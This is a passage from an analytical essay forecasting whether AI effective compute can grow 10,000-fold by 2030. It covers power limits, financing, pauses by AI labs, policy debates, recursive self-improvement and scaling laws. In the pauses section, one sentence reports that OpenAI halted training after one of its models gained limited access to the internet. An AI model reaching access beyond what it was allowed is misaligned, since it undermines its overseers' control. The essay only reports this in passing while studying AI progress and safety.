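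The largest sites do too. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and by November it had 1.5 million. Its power supply includes the owner's gas generation across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI also projected that all eight buildings at Abilene would be running by November 1. According to Kern, Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the other two opened on schedule and includes them in its figure of 824 MW, but Oracle hasn't confirmed that they opened.

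Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio seems to be late. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported in January that Epoch AI expected it to have more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. In November it wasn't among the three largest sites, so it had less than 824 MW of IT power, or less than about 1,150 MW in total if cooling and other equipment add 40%. The estimates could be wrong, and the year wasn't over. Even if the delay is real, the cause could be a shortage of chips or slow construction rather than a lack of power.

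These cases make building look easier than it is. Epoch AI includes planned sites in its list of the largest only when construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, so projects that never got a grid connection or a permit don't appear. The Texas queue and the figures from Data Center Watch suggest that there are many such projects, although some were probably never serious.

Chips are also scarce. Memory makers' customers have signed contracts years ahead, which suggests they expect to have electricity for the chips. Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 weren't running yet, but normal installation delays could explain much of that.

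On this evidence, limited power supply has so far raised costs and influenced where companies build, but it hasn't stopped the best-funded ones. That may change as AI needs more of the total supply. A company can pay extra to get a turbine sooner, but the total number available won't grow until manufacturers expand production. The leading companies can probably keep getting the power they need through 2028. It is much less certain that the whole industry can add 90 GW by 2030, and adding several times that much looks out of reach.

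### Comparing planned power with a 10,000-fold increase

How fast AI power will grow depends partly on how much AI uses now. If the starting point is 30 GW, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, adding 90 GW is a fourfold increase. If AI has already reached 45 GW, it is a threefold increase. Over four years, better chips should multiply the computing done by each watt by about 3.2. The algorithmic gain needed each year for a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute is then

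(10,000 ÷ (growth in power × 3.2))^(1/4)

If power grows threefold, physical compute can grow about 10-fold, and algorithms would have to improve 5.7-fold a year to supply the rest of the 10,000-fold increase. If power grows fourfold, the figures are about 13-fold and 5.3-fold a year. If companies also managed to train with 4-bit numbers, doubling the computing per watt once more, algorithms would have to improve between 4.4-fold and 4.8-fold a year.

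A gain of 5-fold to 6-fold a year is within the range of published estimates, but it is about twice the rate that Genewein and colleagues assumed. It would also be hard to sustain, because the power now planned limits growth in physical compute to between 1.8-fold and 1.9-fold a year.

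## Could the money run out, or could companies and governments choose to slow down?

The 90 GW that the IEA expects data centers to add for AI by the end of the decade would cost roughly $3.4 trillion to $4.5 trillion. The low figure is based on $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, the estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The high figure is based on the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang thinks a gigawatt can cost, according to The Information. Over four years, this comes to about $1 trillion a year. The industry already spends nearly that much. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capital spending on AI (chips, buildings and other long-lasting equipment) would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year.

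The industry could therefore pay for all the power in the IEA's forecast without raising its yearly spending much. The growth that Genewein and colleagues forecast would require far more money, because spending would multiply by 2.5 every year.

### Spending has overtaken cash

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could spend up to $740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon alone forecasts $220 billion, and its chief executive expects "meaningfully more" in 2027 (*Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026)). By late October, the four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, according to a Bloomberg count reported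 in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

Until 2026, these companies paid for their data centers out of the cash their businesses brought in. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at the five had been growing 70% a year since 2023 while their operating cash flow had been growing only 23%, so spending would exceed cash flow in about the third quarter. It did, and over the first nine months of 2026 the five spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over.

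All five still make a profit, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its working life. But the companies now have to find cash elsewhere. They have already cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, so further cuts would free up little cash. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

Investors have started to object. The four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after their October results. The credit rating agency S&P cut Oracle to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Moody's, another agency, still considers the finances of the other four very strong. It put the direct debt of the five companies and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave at about $460 billion, less than the cash the five generated in nine months. They can borrow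 much more if lenders believe in the returns.

Those returns depend largely on what customers pay for AI models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. This total is slightly overstated because Anthropic counts the full price of models sold through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and it puts OpenAI's 2026 compute budget at about $50 billion.

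Anthropic also raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November. That would cover two years of computing at its current spending, but less than a year if spending keeps quadrupling.

### Four more years at 2.5-fold

Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, growth of 2.5-fold a year gives

$1 trillion × 2.5⁴ ≈ $39 trillion in 2030

This is more than the entire US economy and about a third of the world economy. The table compares it with slower growth.

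| Growth in AI spending a year | Spending in 2028 | Spending in 2030 | 2030 spending as a share of today's world economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $6.3 trillion | $39 trillion | about a third |
| 1.7-fold | $2.9 trillion | $8.4 trillion | 7% to 8% |
| 1.4-fold | $2.0 trillion | $3.8 trillion | 3% to 4% |
| None | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | just under 1% |

The 2.5-fold annual growth rate comes from spending on single training runs, which started from a much smaller base. One company can sustain that rate for longer than the whole industry can. At that rate, Anthropic's compute spending would grow from about $40 billion a year now to $1.6 trillion a year in four years, which is more than the whole industry spends today.

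Industry spending could pass a few percent of the world economy only if AI itself produced a large part of the world's income. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, as You and Bye point out, though they don't treat this as a reasonable forecast. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, so growth may already be slowing.

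Wall Street forecasts that the four largest spenders could spend over $1 trillion in 2027, growth of about 1.4-fold. Such forecasts have recently been far too low. Analysts' estimate of 2026 spending by the five companies rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers, plans to increase its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. Still, growth of 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold looks much easier to finance than 2.5-fold.

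### Would investors rather wait and see?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that spending would slow well before the size of the economy limited it. Nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more computing would earn, and investors who funded that increase all at once would lose a fortune if the model earned too little. They will therefore expand in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the returns before deciding on the next one.

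Each step also takes longer than the one before. A company can rent $30 million of computing almost immediately, and buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. A $3 billion project needs a new data center, which takes one to two years to build, and a $300 billion project needs new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning a project and putting the resulting model on the market.

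If investors always wait for one tenfold increase in spending to pay off before starting the next, and each step takes two years, spending grows 3.2-fold a year. If the steps lengthen to three years, growth falls to 2.2-fold, even though investors are no more cautious. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035, but the size of the delay is a rough guess. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI estimates the added lead time at eight months per tenfold increase and says it could be only four.

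OpenAI has since sped up, with a 2026 compute budget about three times as large as in 2025. That counts only modestly against the argument, because projects of this size don't yet depend on new chip factories. The chipmakers' caution in 2023 and 2024 fits the argument better.

The way Anthropic pays for its computing raises a stronger objection. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for this project. Lenders arranged much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue surged.

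The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company that exists only for this deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders, who release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, Google's partner in making the chips, can take over the lease or sell the machines, and then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee, and 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, which is repaid first.

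Five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power account for another $15.2 billion. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack, which rents these data centers on Anthropic's behalf, fails to pay.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading companies. Lenders paid for the next generation of models before seeing how the previous one performed. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 GW in the same way through 2028, which would cost around $900 billion at similar prices.

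But Broadcom guarantees 87% of the chip loan, and such guarantees can't grow without limit. Google's parent company is itself spending more cash than it takes in. Smaller companies have a harder time. The Information introduced a panel of executives from three of them, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, with the claim that capital has become the main bottleneck. These companies rent out AI chips, so they need a lot of money before they earn any.

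Even companies that can borrow may not want to. According to Tech Brew (2026), Amodei would rather lose some customers in the short term than bankrupt Anthropic by overestimating demand. In early 2026, Anthropic was limiting use at peak hours, and OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up chips.

### What if computing gets dearer?

The amount of computing a dollar buys has so far grown about 1.5-fold each year. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that the price of computing could instead rise sharply. Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year and its computing only threefold. For that to continue, the company has to earn a higher profit margin, pay more for each unit of computing, or use a bigger share of its computing to serve customers. Margins are already high, and a company that stopped training new models would fall behind, so Patel concludes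 that much of the extra revenue would go to whoever owns the chips.

If an H100 could do the work of a software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, or 15 times the price at the time of writing. Rental prices had already risen 40% since February. Google was paying SpaceX about twice the market price for 110,000 newer chips.

High prices normally bring in more supply, but Patel thinks chip production will respond slowly. He splits the yearly growth in computing into three parts:

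1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3

The 1.4 comes from better chips, the 1.2 from new factories and the 1.8 from production lines that switch from phones and other devices to AI. By the end of 2027, AI will be using 86% of the most important of these lines, so the 1.8 will soon disappear. Without it, computing would grow about 1.7-fold a year, slightly less than the planned power supply allows. (The 1.2 may be too low now that TSMC is building so much, but Patel expects a shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits to last until at least 2030.)

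Patel himself raises the objection that people may find new supplies and substitutes when something is scarce. That is why the biologist Paul Ehrlich lost his 1980 bet with the economist Julian Simon that a group of metals would get more expensive over ten years. Patel thinks computing is harder to replace than metal. His argument seems weaker where it relies on the engineer's salary. If there were ten million artificial engineers, each might be worth less than one is today, and cheap open-weight models limit what anyone can charge.

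If Patel is right, forecasters can't multiply growth in spending by growth in computing per dollar as if the two were independent. A company could spend 2.5 times as much as the year before but get only 1.7 times the computing because prices had risen, so growth in spending would overstate growth in physical computing.

### Pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behavior fit human values and intentions). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January didn't satisfy him. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. UA.News' *A six-week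 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work.

OpenAI had already paused some training twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

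Delaying one training run by six weeks may delay AI progress overall by much less. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has built a simulation of how research speeds up as AI does more of it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the project's modeling to estimate how much Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

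The delay is so short because researchers can keep improving their methods and testing them in small runs while they wait. A model that starts training in January will therefore be better than one that started in November. Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length could erase a good part of a company's lead and still hardly change when the technology arrives.

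Slowing the research itself has a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because every new model has to go through one, but not much longer, because researchers meanwhile use the previous model,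 which is only slightly worse.

All the uncertainty in the simulation also applies to these results. The comparison between the two measures is more reliable than the number of days, because it depends mainly on whether research continues during the delay.

### The argument over slowing down

In September, Amodei (2026) argued for going slower in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up with capabilities and that "we must make wise use of the time we gain." Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They didn't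 ask for an immediate slowdown.

Other critics want AI companies to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's position to an offer to drive at 85. "You need to stop the car!" Häggström writes. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. In July, it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

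In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits from it, especially in medicine. President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, favor preparing for a slowdown, but they worry about badly designed regulation and write, "We aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides." In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the researcher Nathan Lambert raised the practical difficulty that nobody can measure exactly where the frontier is.

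Much of the disagreement is about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back their models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap might barely change.

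A developer that gives up computing power also loses less of its lead than it seems. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, giving up half of it would set a developer back by less than four months. The loss could be larger, because this calculation ignores any extra slowdown in research.

The United States might not slow down however large its lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

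### Limits, bans and treaties

Competition makes a voluntary slowdown hard to sustain. Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win over its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

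Hours after Amodei's November announcement, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would be flexible, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal, which no other company has to accept, would measure capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

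In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill that would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). The November elections made an AI law more likely, but the president opposes binding rules and can veto it. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better, such as whistleblower protections and tougher security against model theft.

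Outside the United States, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in November for a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The British government announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that it wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Neither effort has produced binding limits, so a forecast for 2030 has to allow for a coordinated slowdown without knowing what form it would take.

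### How a delay moves the date

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time it takes to grow 10,000-fold is

T = 4 ÷ log₁₀ g

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years. If growth stops completely and then resumes at the old rate, the date moves back by the length of the pause. If growth continues at a lower rate instead, the shortfall gets larger every year.

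The table counts from December 2026. The last three rows keep the other two growth rates from the DeepMind footnote, 1.5-fold a year for computing per dollar and threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency.

| What happens | Growth by December 2030 | Date of 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth throughout | 10,000 | December 2030 |
| Everything stops for six weeks | 7,700 | January 2031 |
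| Everything stops for a year | 1,000 | December 2031 |
| Spending grows 1.7-fold a year | 3,400 | mid-2031 |
| Spending grows 1.4-fold a year | 1,600 | December 2031 |
| Spending stays flat | 410 | early 2033 |

In practice, a pause would stop only part of the growth in effective compute. If the world added no computing for a year but algorithms still improved threefold, the 10,000-fold increase would arrive about six months later. If companies kept receiving chips during the pause and stored them, they could make up some of the lost growth afterwards. But the delay could also be longer than the pause if chipmakers lost confidence and cancelled factories.

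The dates for slower spending are probably too early, because algorithms tend to improve more slowly when physical compute grows more slowly. Even using those dates, a drop in spending growth from 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year would delay 10,000-fold growth by about as much as a complete worldwide stop of one year.

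## Could AI systems that do AI research speed the growth up?

All the totals so far are based on algorithms improving by the same factor every year. But AI companies increasingly use AI to improve their algorithms, so the rate could rise. Better AI can do more research on algorithms, better algorithms raise effective compute, and more effective compute makes better AI. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model for research, in an attempt to slow this loop.

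### How much each doubling costs

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the loop with a standard equation from growth economics. Leaving out an allowance for duplicated work, it is

growth rate of A = δ × R ÷ A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Developers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data, so each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the last. The steady growth of recent years has therefore needed a growing workforce. For example, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year.

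Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. If the next doubling requires exactly twice as much research as the last, it takes the same time and growth stays exponential. If it requires less than twice as much, growth accelerates, and if it requires more, growth slows. The table starts from a doubling time of eight months, which is close to the threefold annual rate.

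| Cost of each doubling, relative to the last | Months for the first four doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8, 6, 4.5, 3.4 | accelerates |
| 2 times | 8, 8, 8, 8 | stays exponential |
| 3 times | 8, 12, 18, 27 | fades |

Accelerating growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. The growth rate rises as the quantity grows, whereas a quantity growing exponentially multiplies by the same factor every year. If the doubling times in the top row kept shrinking by a quarter, they would add up to 32 months, so the equation gives infinitely many doublings in that time.

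Hyperbolic growth would become infinite in a finite time, which no real system can do. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow the growth long before then, as typically happens in finite natural systems, producing an S-shaped curve that steepens and then levels off. They don't know when the frictions would start to matter, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. Early data can't settle the question, since the lower part of an S-shaped curve can look just like hyperbolic growth.

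Growth doesn't have to be hyperbolic to upset a forecast for 2030. Algorithms that improve 3-fold a year for four years give a gain of 81-fold. If the rate rises to 9-fold for the last two years, the gain is

3 × 3 × 9 × 9 = 729

At 9-fold a year, each year brings as much progress as two years did before. Physical compute would then have to grow only about 14-fold, instead of 123-fold, for effective compute to grow 10,000-fold. The power now planned could support 10-fold to 13-fold growth in physical compute, so doubling the pace of research from the end of 2028 would nearly make up for the power shortage.

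### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

*Efficiency vs Capability* estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which implies that each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.9 times as much research as the last. That is just under the threshold of 2 for acceleration, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 4.7, which includes both rapid acceleration and rapid fading. Even if 1.9 is right, the acceleration would start slowly. If the first doubling took eight months, each later one would be about 4% shorter than the last, and the gain over four years would be about 110-fold instead of 64-fold.

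The loop also needs AI that can do most of the research. If some tasks still require people, the rest of the work will have to wait for them, however cheap AI labor becomes. The paper estimates how fast such tasks are disappearing by using time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days, and the paper calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. It estimates returns to capability at 3.45, and anything above 1 is enough, but the interval of 0.60 to 8.22 is again very wide.

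Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. According to the paper, this figure shouldn't be read as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations, and some past efficiency gains depended on larger training runs, which wouldn't be possible with a fixed stock of chips.

The capability estimate may be too high because it comes from benchmark tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than these tasks. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

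### How much research can AI do now?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so part of the increase may come from changes in what they delegate.

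People still supplied most of the main ideas. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same report, OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the key ideas behind the company's two latest models. Some pretraining researchers said they had worked out ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent.

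Choosing good experiments is a different skill from carrying them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose them on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

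Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Models are therefore reaching good answers much sooner, but the quality of their final results when they can use the whole 40 hours has kept doubling about every 15 months.

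None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one. The problems also came with a quick and reliable score. When the researchers withheld the score on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier Claude model fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant.

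Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a clear target. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing and model use. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising directions after weak tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The study covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

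### Experiments need chips

An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until somebody tests it, and testing requires physical compute. If AI makes research labor abundant while chips stay scarce, researchers will spend their time waiting for results. OpenAI has said that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the researchers also had more compute by then.

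Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With ten times the labor and the same compute, progress is only 3.5 times as fast. This makes the loop much harder to sustain on a fixed stock of chips. A doubling of efficiency still doubles AI labor, but it speeds up research only 1.46-fold, so growth accelerates only if the next doubling costs less than 1.46 times the last. The central estimate of 1.9 is well above that. (It also counts only growth in staff. Computing at OpenAI has grown faster than staff, and including it would make each doubling look even more expensive.)

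But the world's stock of chips is growing. Suppose AI does all the research labor and each doubling of efficiency costs twice as much research as the last. In orders of magnitude a year, the formula then gives

growth in algorithmic efficiency = growth in physical compute ÷ 0.45

If physical compute grew 2.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 7.7-fold a year. If a shortage of power held physical compute growth to 1.9-fold, that rate would be about 4.2-fold. Chips and power would still limit algorithmic progress, but it would be faster than today's threefold a year. These rates are sensitive to how much more research each doubling of efficiency requires. If each doubling required 1.9 times as much research as the last instead of twice as much, the 7.7-fold rate would rise to about 11-fold.

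The formula may be too generous because it assumes that extra labor always helps. Published estimates of whether research labor can replace compute range from easily to not at all. If it can't, a million more AI researchers would add nothing once experiments were using all the available chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest a reply, because a researcher who needs half as much computing to reach the same result has, in effect, twice the chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the probability that better judgment alone would cause an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at choosing experiments improves as fast for experiments on thousands of chips as for experiments on one.

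AI could also spend more time thinking about each experiment before running it. When Jaffe and Sherburn made a model keep working between experiments, it got 1.38 times as much out of each unit of computing, but the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

### Has growth sped up yet?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its best guess is that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a capability index developed by Epoch AI, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian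 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

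Tadepalli disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers get more done with AI has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and this experiment compute is separate from the training compute METR ruled out. Accounting for it brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Other estimates of how much AI helps are lower than METR's. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that each researcher's output had more than doubled. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labor without adding compute makes progress 46% faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. By the same formula, the agents would be making progress only 17% to 32% faster.

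OpenAI's models have also accelerated less. The Russian account reports that they have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's version of the capability index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. A new method like that can speed up growth for a while without any feedback loop.

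METR's result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that if only public models are counted, one could still argue for a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further caveats from METR: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

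A rough calculation converts METR's figures into rates of algorithmic improvement. It assumes that the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and that before the acceleration physical compute grew 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. If physical compute keeps growing 4-fold a year, progress at 1.9 times the old pace requires algorithms to improve about 28-fold a year. That seems too high to be a general gain in efficiency, and some of it probably comes from training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, algorithms would improve about 6-fold a year. If the whole field could sustain even that rate for four years, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold with the power now planned.

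## What would 10,000 times the effective compute change in what AI can do?

Researchers can't reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do after a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. They have several rough methods for estimating ability from compute, and the results range from better versions of today's tools to systems far beyond any human expert.

### Scaling laws

The simplest scaling law uses only training compute C. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as a small power of C:

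loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. With 10,000 times the compute, the loss falls to 10,000^(−0.05), or about 63%, of its former value. A loss of 2 would fall to 1.26, raising the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token from 14% to 28%. The real improvement would be smaller, because no model can predict text perfectly, which this simple formula ignores.

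Even a small fall in loss from 10,000 times the effective compute can mean a large gain in ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose a model writes a program of 1,000 tokens, of which 980 are routine and 20 depend on understanding the problem. A better model raises the probability of each of those 20 from 10% to 80% and predicts the others no better. The average loss falls by only 0.04, but the chance of getting all 20 right rises from practically zero to about 1%. Given a few hundred attempts and a way to check them, the better model will probably produce a working program, while the old one almost certainly would not.

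A model could also achieve the same 0.04 drop by giving every correct token a 4% higher probability, including spaces and variable names, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. We therefore can't tell from the size of a drop in loss which abilities come with it.

### Perplexity at OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading developers rarely publish their losses, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measures the loss, also called log-perplexity, on part of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. A model with a loss of about 0.76, less than a quarter below GPT-3.5's, began solving open problems in mathematics.

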